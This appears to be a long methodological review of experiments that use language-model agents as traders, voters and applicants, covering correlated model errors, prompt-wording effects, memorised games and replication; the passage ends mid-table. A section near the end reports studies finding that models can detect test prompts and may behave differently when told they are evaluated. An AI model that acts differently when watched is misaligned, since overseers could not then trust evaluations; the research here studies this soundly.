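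Even a dozen models is a small sample. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, statistical tests on panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends treating comparisons of very few models as descriptions of those models only, and generalising over independently sampled test questions instead. In a market experiment, this would mean drawing many sets of values and costs at random. The experimenter could then say how a rule affects one model across a class of environments, which is useful even if the result may not apply to other models.

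### One subject or a whole population?

Economists disagree about what a single model's answers represent. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two views, that the model is one subject whose answers vary from one occasion to the next, and that it stands for a whole population from which each answer is a random draw. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that fresh runs may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but argues that counting them as separate participants makes the sample look larger than it is.

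In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models played a game in which they proposed laws, justified them and voted. Some groups consisted of five copies of one model and others of ten different models. Hota and Jokinen ran statistical tests only on the mixed groups because, they write, the groups of copies "simply duplicate the same model across agents and thus preclude formal inference".

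Groups made of copies of one model can't support conclusions about AI agents in general, but they can support conclusions about that model. Forty fresh groups of five Llama 2 agents, for example, would be enough to test whether such groups vote differently under two rules. Hota and Jokinen had good reason to be cautious, because they had only four groups per model, one for each legal scenario. But their mixed groups have much the same limitation, since the same ten models took part in all 24 runs. Their test of whether some models win more often also counts wins over 120 rounds, although the agents remembered earlier rounds of the same run. The test therefore supports a ranking of these ten models only when they are grouped with one another, and with less certainty than 120 independent rounds would give.

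### Five voters who share their mistakes

Dependence between participants also changes what a group can achieve. Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least three are right is

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If all five always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, like any one of them. Now suppose that on a randomly chosen half of the questions they all give one shared answer, and on the other half they answer independently. The majority is then right with probability

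½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.84 = 0.77.

The correlation between any two voters' errors in this mixed case is 0.5, so by Kish's formula the five votes are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ones. Adding voters does not solve the problem:

| Number of voters | Independent | Half shared, half independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% | 70% |
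| No limit | 100% | 85% | 70% |

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *SoK*, a study of markets in which AI agents pay one another for work. If each voter is wrong with probability *e* and the errors have correlation ρ, some committees will be wrong at least ρ × *e* of the time, however large they are. Here that minimum is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.

Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. They are still not independent voters, since they all have the same chance of being right on a given question. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest averages 70%. A majority of five copies is right on 99% of the easy questions and 1% of the hard ones, or about 75% overall. A thousand copies would also score about 75%,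 because the majority would be wrong on almost every hard question.

### Different models, similar errors

Replacing the copies with models from different companies would help if those models made different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while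 fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on another set of questions, whose right answers did not come from a poll, the nine votes were worth only 2.0 independent votes. Rewording the prompt and making the models' answers more random changed almost nothing, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although Kohli estimated this from pooled answers without tracking individuals.

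Keeping only the best model from each family also failed to help, and reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. A likely reason is that selecting the best models can make a panel less diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also made more similar errors. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random.

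Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a correct answer was outvoted on about 14% of questions. To use the best model instead of the vote, a user would need an independent way to identify it.

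### The 624 committees

Sun and colleagues tested how much the choice of committee members matters. Eight models scored 120 answers, 72 of which human raters had considered inadequate. The researchers recombined the recorded votes into every possible committee of one, two, three, five or seven models. They tested each of these 156 committees with two voting rules and two ways of reading the models' replies, for a total of 624 configurations.

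Under majority rule, with the more lenient reading of replies, single models approved between 19 and 67 of the 72 inadequate answers, while committees of seven approved between 42 and 50. The median number approved stayed between 44 and 45 for committees of one, three, five and seven. A larger committee protected against an unlucky choice of model but did not improve the typical result.

Shared errors may not fully explain this, because the individual models were also poor judges. Five of the eight approved more than half of the inadequate answers, so a majority would often approve such answers even if the models' errors were independent. Sun and colleagues note that separating the two causes requires a comparison with artificial votes that have the same approval rates but are independent. The narrower range is also partly automatic, since any two committees of seven drawn from the same eight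 models share at least six members and their results can't differ much. The researchers therefore present the figures as a measure of how much the results depend on which of these eight models are chosen, and 624 can't usefully be treated as a sample size.

The effect of adding a member also depended on the voting rule. A committee of Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B approved 17 inadequate answers when both had to agree. Adding Ministral 3 3B as a third member reduced the number to 13 under unanimity but raised it to 34 under majority rule. An experimenter who changed the committee and the rule together could attribute either result to the wrong cause.

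### Copies that choose alike

Similarity matters outside voting as well. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a month and so on. In one version any valid answer would do. In the others, participants got a reward if they matched, or differed from, another participant. The people could earn a $1 bonus, while the models only read about a reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

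| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the goal, but copies still gave far more similar answers than people did. The models could readily list many valid answers, and when the researchers had each model write such a list and pick from it at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time.

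Copies that think alike could easily distort a test of market rules by making a rule look worse than it would with buyers who choose independently. In Chupilkin's posted-offer market, three buyers who each choose at random among three equally priced sellers realise 70.4% of the possible gains on average. If all three choose the same seller, for example because that seller is first on the list, only one trade happens and the average falls to 33.3%.

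Language models also behave less variably than people in asset markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), an earlier version of Henning and colleagues' paper, reports that traders in their markets ended with unusually similar portfolios. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that models used less varied strategies than people in markets where participants forecast prices. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the general pattern an "average persona", meaning that a model may match people's average behaviour but vary too little around it.

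### Conventions that differ by model

Interaction can make copies of a model even more alike. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested groups of 24 copies of one model in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters, and both gained points if their names matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and no prompt mentioned a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one name by about the fifteenth round.

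Some names won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had shown no measurable preference on their first move. The bias appeared only once the agents had history to respond to, so tests of single agents would have missed it. When 24 agents use the same name at the end of a run, they provide one observation of a convention, because each agent's choice depends on what it saw the others do.

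Adding copies of one model makes a group's outcome more consistent, but doesn't make it more likely to hold for other models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used each model's measured response probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes. As populations grew, the same word won more often, until in most cases it won every time. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups based on GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

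### Mixed groups and personas

Mixing models, an obvious remedy, may not produce a group that behaves like the average of its members. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar naming game with groups of 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless label. In all seven families tested, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. In groups that mixed two Claude models, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, with no clear leader. Since a group that starts with three opinions can end up repeating that of its strongest model, an experimenter who wants separate opinions should collect them before the agents talk.

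Comparing mixed groups with groups of copies also requires keeping everything else the same. In *NomicLaw*, most models voted for their own proposals less than a third of the time in mixed groups, but in groups of copies Llama 2 did so 87% of the time and Qwen3 74%. Agents also returned votes more often in groups of copies, 45% of the time compared with 16%. But the mixed groups had ten members and the others five. An agent that votes at random picks itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five, so group size explains some of the difference in self-voting. Group size explains all of the difference in a third measure, the share of possible voting links that agents used. Hota and Jokinen report a share of 0.11 in mixed groups and 0.25 in groups of copies, and interpret this as denser support among copies. But when each of n agents casts one vote, the share is always 1/(n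 − 1), however they vote, which is 1/9 for ten agents and 1/4 for five.

Giving each copy a different persona in its prompt, such as an age, occupation or character, is cheaper than adding more models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) explains that personas vary the agents in a structured way, while repeated calls with the same prompt only produce more draws from one distribution. However, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that models may drift back to generic behaviour, and that forcing them to stay in character can produce caricatures. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the term "persona collapse" for the loss of differences that different personas should produce.

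Ballestero and colleagues tested personas by giving each model the characteristics of 50 people from their human sample. This moved the models' results closer to the people's, but the models still agreed too often when they were supposed to differ. Personas did not help pairs of different models differ, and made them worse at matching. Personas may still be useful if the experimenter checks that they change behaviour in the market or vote being tested, and uses the same set under every rule. Copies of one model with different personas are still not independent participants, because they share the model's knowledge and blind spots.

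A better approach is to treat the make-up of the group as an experimental treatment. For the eight-trader market, an experimenter could run groups with eight copies of model A, eight copies of model B, and four of each, all under both rules. In the mixed groups, the experimenter should assign values and costs at random, because otherwise one model might receive more favourable ones. Comparing the groups would show whether the rule's effect depends on which models are in the market. It may well do so, since the mix of models made a large difference to bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' markets.

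This requires several groups for each mixture. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) sensibly matched its mixed groups to human groups in size and number of sessions, but this left several sizes with only one session, too few to separate the effect of the mixture from chance.

### When identical agents are an advantage

Using copies of one model does make it easier to compare two rules. Experimental economists work hard to make the participants under each rule comparable, and copies of one model are comparable from the start. If GPT-5 trades under both rules, better results under one of them can't come from more talented traders. The experimenter can also do things that are impossible with people, such as placing two copies at the same point in a negotiation and changing one line of what they see, as Ali did.

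This argument is correct when the question is how a rule affects one particular model. Copies are also the right participants if the real system will consist of copies. A company that plans to run a thousand instances of one model needs to know what happens when they all make the same mistake, and mixing in other models would hide that. Copies also work fairly well in markets with assigned values and costs, because the experimenter supplies the differences that make trade worthwhile.

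The argument fails for rules that depend on differences between participants. Majority voting on a factual question improves on a single voter only if the voters make different errors. It would look useless in a test with five identical voters, even if it works well for groups whose members differ. The argument also fails when the conclusion is about AI agents in general. Lin warns that low variation between responses can make an effect look stronger statistically than it is in practice. With enough runs of one model, even a half-point difference in efficiency becomes statistically significant, though it may be too small to matter and may reverse with the next model.

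Reporting the effect separately for each model makes such reversals visible. Chupilkin's call market was more efficient than bilateral bargaining with all four models. That result is more informative than the average gap, but it is still limited evidence about other models. If the effect of a rule were equally likely to go either way in each new model, it would go the same way in all four models one time in eight, and in all six of six models about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are unrelated, but two of Chupilkin's four, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, come from the same developer.

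## Instructions, wording and what the model already knows

An effect that appears in every model tested may still depend on the text used to describe the market. In experiments with people, that text is the written instructions, which experimental economists consider part of the experiment and have firm conventions for writing.

### What laboratory instructions guard against

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reprints the instructions from Plott and Smith's 1978 markets. The instructions describe a market for one commodity without naming it, because people who think they are trading meat might let their feelings about meat affect their trading. They explain profit with the example of a seller who earns $10 by selling two units for a total of $200 when the units cost $190 to produce. They also state that the real figures will be different,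 so that nobody takes $100 per unit as a hint about the right price.

Hints matter because participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, adding the sentence "Note that he relies on you" made people more generous. Each of the usual practices guards against a particular threat:

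| Practice | Threat |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Feelings about a product or role compete with the assigned goal |
| Worked examples and comprehension questions | A misunderstanding looks like a preference |
| Practice periods | Early mistakes with the software look like an effect of the rule |
| No deception | People who distrust the stated payoffs stop responding to them, now or in later experiments |
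| No talking, and fixed information between periods | Some groups learn more than others, or work out the hypothesis |

Most of these laboratory practices carry over to language models. Comprehension questions are easy to add, yet only one of the twelve published language-model experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed used them. An experimenter who compares two market rules should ask these questions under both, because a model may interpret one rule correctly and misread the other. The case for banning deception is weaker, because a model with no memory of earlier sessions can't carry distrust into later ones, though published transcripts could still end up in a later model's training data.

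### The same choice in different words

Wang and colleagues also tested how the format of a prompt affects a model's consistency. Four models each made 25 decisions about dividing a budget, and the researchers scored their consistency out of 1. On choices about risk, asking for all 25 decisions in one prompt instead of one at a time lowered a small Llama model's score from 0.953 to 0.841 and a small Qwen model's from 0.980 to 0.739. Offering multiple-choice answers instead of letting the models name any amount lowered Llama's score to 0.853 and Qwen's to 0.902. Neither change moved the scores of GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3 by as much as 0.01. Varying the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) between 0 and 1 made no difference to any model's consistency.

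The larger models were less stable in games about sharing, contributing and taking risks. Asking for multiple-choice answers significantly changed the average decision in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, and giving the model a persona changed it significantly in 100 of 280 comparisons. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, and even a small change can be significant. In the budget decisions, for example, a rise in GPT-4o's score from 0.994 to 1.000 was statistically significant.

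In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs. Using some of the descriptions, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared its performance on a new description with that of a formula fitted to that description. The gap can range from 0, meaning the first formula does just as well, to 1. For four fairly small models, it averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, and between 0.46 and 0.53 for games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common fund.

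The gap is a worst case, the most that any score between 0 and 1 could change. By another, more modest measure, the description explained 7.6 percentage points of the variation in choices beyond what the payoffs explained, or 3.4 points when the models reasoned step by step. In the ultimatum game, however, reasoning widened the gap, perhaps because each story prompted different thoughts about fairness.

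A market with assigned values and costs is probably closer to the lotteries than to the trust game, but a committee that divides money is not. In either case, using the same wording under both rules is not enough, because the difference between the rules may hold only for that wording.

### One matching market, three stories

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino varied both the matching rule and the story in the prompt. Their markets have no prices, and five applicants each want one of five places. The prompt describes the applicants and places as job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Each applicant ranks the places, and the rule turns the rankings into matches. The researchers used five sets of preferences and ran every combination of rule, story and preference set 100 times each with GPT-5.2 and Gemini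 2.5 Flash.

In a smaller example of how the rules work, students 1, 2 and 3 apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. School X prefers student 1, then 3, then 2. School Y prefers student 2, then 1, then 3.

| Student | True ranking | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Top trading cycles | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z | Y | X | X | Z |
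| 3 | X, Y, Z | Z | Z | Z | X |

Under deferred acceptance, each student applies to their favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school drops the student it is holding if it prefers a new applicant. Here student 3 pushes student 2 out of X, student 2 pushes student 1 out of Y, and student 1 pushes student 3 out of X. Students 1 and 2 end up with their second choices and would both like to swap.

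Student 3's brief stay at X made student 2 lose a place and did not benefit student 3. The efficiency-adjusted version therefore deletes student 3's application to X and runs the procedure again, which gives students 1 and 2 their first choices.

Top trading cycles reaches the same result in another way. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student it ranks highest. Student 1 points to Y, Y to student 2, student 2 to X, and X back to student 1. Every student in such a loop gets the school they point to, and the remaining students repeat the process.

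Under the Boston rule, every acceptance is final. Student 2 loses X to student 3, finds Y already full and gets Z. Student 2 would have got Y by falsely ranking it first. Under a fifth rule, random serial dictatorship, students take turns in random order, each picking from the remaining places.

A rule is strategy-proof if no applicant can ever gain by submitting a false ranking. Deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and random serial dictatorship have this property. The Boston rule lacks it, and so does the efficiency-adjusted rule, although lying pays there only with some sets of preferences. The share of truthful rankings was:

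| Rule | Strategy-proof | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The first two rows are a fairly close comparison of people and models, because Hoshino and colleagues took the preferences and the explanation of the rules from the experiment with people. The human figures in the last row come from studies with different instructions. The models were more truthful under the rule that can't reward lying, as theory predicts, but people showed the opposite pattern.

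Top trading cycles did not fit that pattern. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under it than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but Gemini was less truthful, mostly at rates between 70% and 90%. Under a strategy-proof rule, telling the truth is always a best reply, but an applicant still has to notice this, and following loops of students and schools pointing to one another is harder than picking the best remaining place. In three of the five sets of preferences, nobody could gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule either, so there was no theoretical reason to expect a difference in those cases.

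The study counts any departure from the true ranking as a lie, which may also matter. Under top trading cycles, student 1 in the example gets Y whatever comes below it on the list, so swapping X and Z makes no difference. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the same swap would leave student 1 at Z. A model that is careless about its lower choices would therefore look equally dishonest under both rules but get a worse result under only one. This can't be the whole explanation. With truthful rankings, top trading cycles always gives an efficient outcome, meaning no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some versions of the job market it did so in fewer than half of the runs, so many of the false rankings did harm.

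The story also changed the results. Truthful rankings were 3.8 percentage points less common in the job market than in the school market, and efficient outcomes were 6.6 points less common. The first gap is probably nearer 5 points, because the average seems to count two free-negotiation markets, in which nobody submits a ranking, as zeros. The drop came mainly from GPT-5.2 and affected deferred acceptance, the efficiency-adjusted rule and top trading cycles, while random serial dictatorship stayed close to 100%. An experiment with only the job story would therefore have found a larger advantage for random serial dictatorship than one with only the school story.

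### Games the models have read about

The written reasoning of some of Hoshino and colleagues' agents included the names of the matching rules and the best strategy, although the prompts gave neither. The 95% under deferred acceptance may therefore come from papers in the models' training data rather than from reasoning about the incentives. This difference matters for a newly invented rule that no paper describes, but not for a school board that plans to use deferred acceptance with these models, because their training data will include the same papers.

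People can have the same advantage, as Smith's class of graduate students in economic theory may have, but models usually have prior knowledge. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulations with language-model agents. For its September 2026 version, the researchers showed six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked what the simulation was meant to study. The models were right 65% of the time overall, 95% for bargaining games, 62% for markets and 44% for group decisions. A model that can answer this question when asked may not think about it while playing, so recognition may be a problem less often than these figures suggest.

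Changing how a prompt labels an experiment can test whether recognising it affects a model's behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used a classic conformity test, in which several scripted participants give the same obviously wrong answer before the real participant replies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt called the experiment a routine task, but followed it 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. The name may have worked as an instruction to conform, so this is not clear evidence of recognition.

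Disguising the content is a better test of whether a model is remembering an experiment. Bose replaced the lines in the famous line-matching task with strings of invented symbols. When the prompt included the experiment's name and an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time with the lines and 4% with the symbols. A model recalling the textbook version would be expected to show this gap, although the two tasks may not be equally difficult.

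An experimenter can also change how a game is presented without changing its structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a version of tic-tac-toe in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, every winning set is a row, column or diagonal, so the winning moves are the same as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the eight-trader market, the experimenter could add 23 to every value, cost and price limit. The gains from trade and the efficient trades would stay the same, but a price the model remembered from the original market would be wrong.

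*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes inventing new games and searching large public training sets for them before the test. This makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as memorization. But developers don't publish all their training data, and a search for a game's name or payoffs can miss the same game described in different words.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, instead withheld the payoff formula. Their agents fish in a shared lake, pay to punish each other if they wish, and vote on a written norm. After each round's fishing, the remaining stock R grows by

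rR(1 − R/K),

where K is the most fish the lake can hold. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, at rK/4 per round. If K is 100, the group can take 5 fish per round forever when *r* is 0.2, and 15 when *r* is 0.6. An agent that knew the formula could calculate this or remember it from a textbook. These agents saw only their own results and those of some of the others. When *r* was 0.6, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, while groups running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30.

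The design makes it harder for agents to recite a known solution, but an overfished lake is a familiar story. Gupta and colleagues varied the lake's growth, the agents' starting attitudes and their ways of coordinating, but not whether the agents knew the formula, so the effect of hiding the formula is unknown. Hiding it also weakens the experimenter's control over goals, since induced value requires participants to know how their choices lead to rewards. A group that empties the lake may be selfish or have misjudged how fast fish breed.

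### Does a model behave differently in a test?

People in a laboratory always know they are in an experiment. A model may have to infer it, and there is good evidence that many can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. But according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), much of what looks like awareness is a response to format. When the researchers swapped the formats of test and ordinary prompts, the best score for telling them apart was 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

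Whether awareness of a test changes behaviour is less settled. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested, though the note may also have worked as a warning to be careful. Without it, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and co-authors in which models' stated awareness had only a limited effect on their behaviour. So telling a model about a test can clearly change its behaviour, but the evidence on unprompted suspicion is mixed.

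None of these studies compared market or voting rules. If knowing they are being tested makes agents equally cautious under two rules, the difference between the rules may remain. This awareness is more likely to distort the comparison when one rule looks more like a test than the other. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, for example, an overseer who punishes collusion may reveal to the agents what the experiment is about. An experimenter could add the evaluation note to half of the markets under each rule. If the rule has the same effect with and without the note, awareness is a less likely explanation for that effect.

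### What counts as an experienced model

For people, experience usually means having taken part in an earlier session under the same rules. They may forget the prices but keep the skill for the next session.

A language model usually learns nothing lasting from a session, because its trained parameters stay fixed and it adapts only to the text in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If the software deletes the record of earlier periods, the model loses what it learned from them. But while the record is there, the model has every past price in front of it, which no human trader does. Models also differ in how they use this record. In Gupta and colleagues' lake experiment, DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting the fishing effort it proposed as a norm, while GPT-4o hardly changed its proposals.

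A language-model trader could count as experienced if its prompt contains the full record of an earlier session with the same rules but different values and costs. Training on texts about double auctions is more like taking an economics course. Fine-tuning a model on past sessions is closer to human practice than putting a record in the prompt, because the change lasts, but it may also alter the model in other ways.

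To measure the effect of experience, an experimenter could give some traders the record of an earlier market and others an equally long record of an unrelated task. This would separate what the traders learned from the effect of a longer prompt. The market records should come from many sessions. Otherwise every trader given a market record would have seen the same prices, and a habit picked up from one unusual session could look like an effect of the market rule.

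## Repeating the experiment: replication and reporting

A research team can test several models and reword its prompts but still miss a quirk in its own software. Smith's 1980 standard was that other laboratories should repeat a result with their own participants, to guard against quirks of both the researcher and the subjects.

One of Smith's examples is a market with two seasons. Buyers value the good more in the "yellow" season than in the "blue" one, and two speculators may buy in the blue season and resell in the yellow. When Miller, Plott and Smith ran this market, speculation brought prices close to the theoretical level by the third period. Williams repeated it with different people and got essentially the same result, so the result was unlikely to depend on the first group of people. He also showed that the speculators mattered by running a version without them, in which the price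 gap between the seasons widened from one period to the next.

Smith also reports two markets in which demand kept rising, one with Stanford undergraduates and one with schoolteachers at Purdue. Prices eventually overshot the equilibrium in both, by about 5 cents and 10 cents. The similar results are evidence that the overshoot wasn't peculiar to the students, but both come from the same researcher, so it could still depend on how he ran the experiments.

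Repeating an experiment is practical only if the original materials are available. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, recall that the field's pioneers wanted others to adopt their methods, so they persuaded journals to print instructions and even original data. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues needed access of this kind to reanalyse Smith's 1965 data. Teachers also rerun the old designs with new groups. *Efficiency in Markets*, an undated working paper, describes classroom experiments in Prague, including Smith's double auction, with 121 students from 26 countries. Most of the students came from post-Soviet countries. The outcomes were again efficient.

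### How often results hold up

Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments that two leading economics journals published between 2011 and 2014. They posted their plans in advance, sent them to the original authors, and recruited enough people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Eleven of the 18 experiments (61%) again gave a significant effect in the same direction. If all the original estimates had been accurate, about 92% should have done so. The new effects averaged 66% of the original size, and four were close to zero.

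Effects would shrink like this if journals mostly published significant results. Suppose a new market rule raises efficiency by 5 percentage points, and each experiment estimates the effect with a standard error of 3. An estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 5.9, which happens in 38% of experiments. The significant estimates average 8.0, so an exact repetition would on average produce an estimate 63% as large as the published one. A second team that based its sample size on the published effect would also recruit too few people, because a sample with a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points has only a 53% chance of detecting one of 5. Some replications may therefore fail even though the effect is real, because it is smaller than published.

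Studies with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the eight with a p-value below 0.01, only one failed to replicate. In a similar project in psychology, 36% of the positive findings replicated, and interactions did worse than simple effects. Research on AI collectives may face the same problem, because the claim that the best model depends on the rules is an interaction. With equal numbers of markets for two models under two rules, the difference between the models' responses to a change of rule has four times the variance of their average response, so measuring the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many markets.

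Double auctions have a better replication record than most experiments. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (2020) analyses about 2,000 classroom experiments from ten countries and regions, including 9,023 trading periods. The data came from MobLab, a teaching platform in which two of the paper's authors own stakes. Prices began about 15% above equilibrium on average and finished within 2% of it. Trading volume was about 10% below equilibrium.

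The same platform ran the ultimatum game, and its results varied more from place to place. By one standard measure, real differences between countries account for 87% of the variation in countries' average offers, but only 18% of the variation in their final market prices. Spanish students made the lowest offers, but all of them were taking game theory, and game theory students offer less elsewhere too. Local ideas of fairness seem to have less influence when traders compete than when people bargain in pairs. Results can also change when the same people repeat the task, as they did in Sauermann's committees, whose choices moved away from the core.

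The classroom data also give a better human benchmark for language models than Smith's single session from 1962. Alpha, which measures how far prices are from equilibrium, averaged 27.9 in the classrooms, mostly over the first three periods, and efficiency averaged 81.5%. In Struski and colleagues' market, the three language models had first-round alphas of 20 to 28, which is ordinary for beginners. Smith's traders, at 11.8, did far better than the average classroom. Improvement with practice is harder to compare because few classes played more than three periods. A curve fitted to the classroom data predicts an alpha of 8.6 after 25 periods. GPT-5.4 mini had reached 11.7 after five, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no steady improvement. The comparison is rough because the students were mostly unpaid and traded with different values and costs, but GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model,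 looks much more like a human trader when compared with the classrooms than with Smith's session.

### Four ways to repeat an AI experiment

With people, a new session changes the participants and usually little else. With language models, an experimenter can choose what to change:

| Repetition | What changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, new random seeds | The order of turns and the random part of the model's replies | Chance produced part of the original result |
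| Reworded prompts | The text, but not the rules or payoffs | The result depends on the wording |
| Another model | The participants | The result is specific to the original model |
| Fresh implementation | The software, which someone writes anew from the published description | The original code had an error, or the description omitted something important |

Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds is the easiest test of a result but also the weakest, because every run has the same bugs and the same wording. Rewording the prompts is almost as easy, yet *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reports that researchers rarely carry out such checks. It recommends rephrasing prompts and persona descriptions, and varying the starting conditions and model settings.

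A fresh implementation is the closest equivalent of another laboratory repeating the work. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, 2026) rebuilt a published naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared name, and varied six choices that the rebuilding required. One easily overlooked instruction in the original paper was that the model should answer as an outside observer, not as a player. Leaving it out raised the share of groups that settled on the agents' individual favourite from 35% to 100% and made the groups agree three times as fast. Rerunning either version with a thousand new seeds would have confirmed that version's result without revealing the effect of the instruction.

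Researchers can also recalculate the results from saved transcripts, which tests the analysis but not the experiment. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes this from rerunning the models. The released transcripts are for reproducing its exact numbers, while a rerun tests whether the procedure still gives comparable results.

Rerunning an experiment with AI agents rarely gives identical output, even with fixed seeds. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a model on a local computer chose different actions in response to identical requests, although its temperature was set to zero to remove randomness. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, therefore propose counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. For a market, that means comparing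 the average and spread of efficiency over many runs. The experimenter should decide in advance how similar the distributions must be, since two small samples can look alike just because both are noisy.

It helps to state exactly what a repetition changed, because fields use different terms for the same kind of repetition. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call repeating a study with its original code and data "replicability", while the ACM, the main professional society in computing, calls it "reproducibility".

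### Two repetitions of Smith's market

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, gave Smith's first market to language models two years before Struski and colleagues did. They concluded that the models lacked the capacity to reach equilibrium. Struski and colleagues found partial convergence with one of their three models. Both studies used 11 buyers, 11 sellers and Smith's values and costs, but much else was different:

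| | Jia and Yuan | Struski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "ChatGPT-4.0" | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
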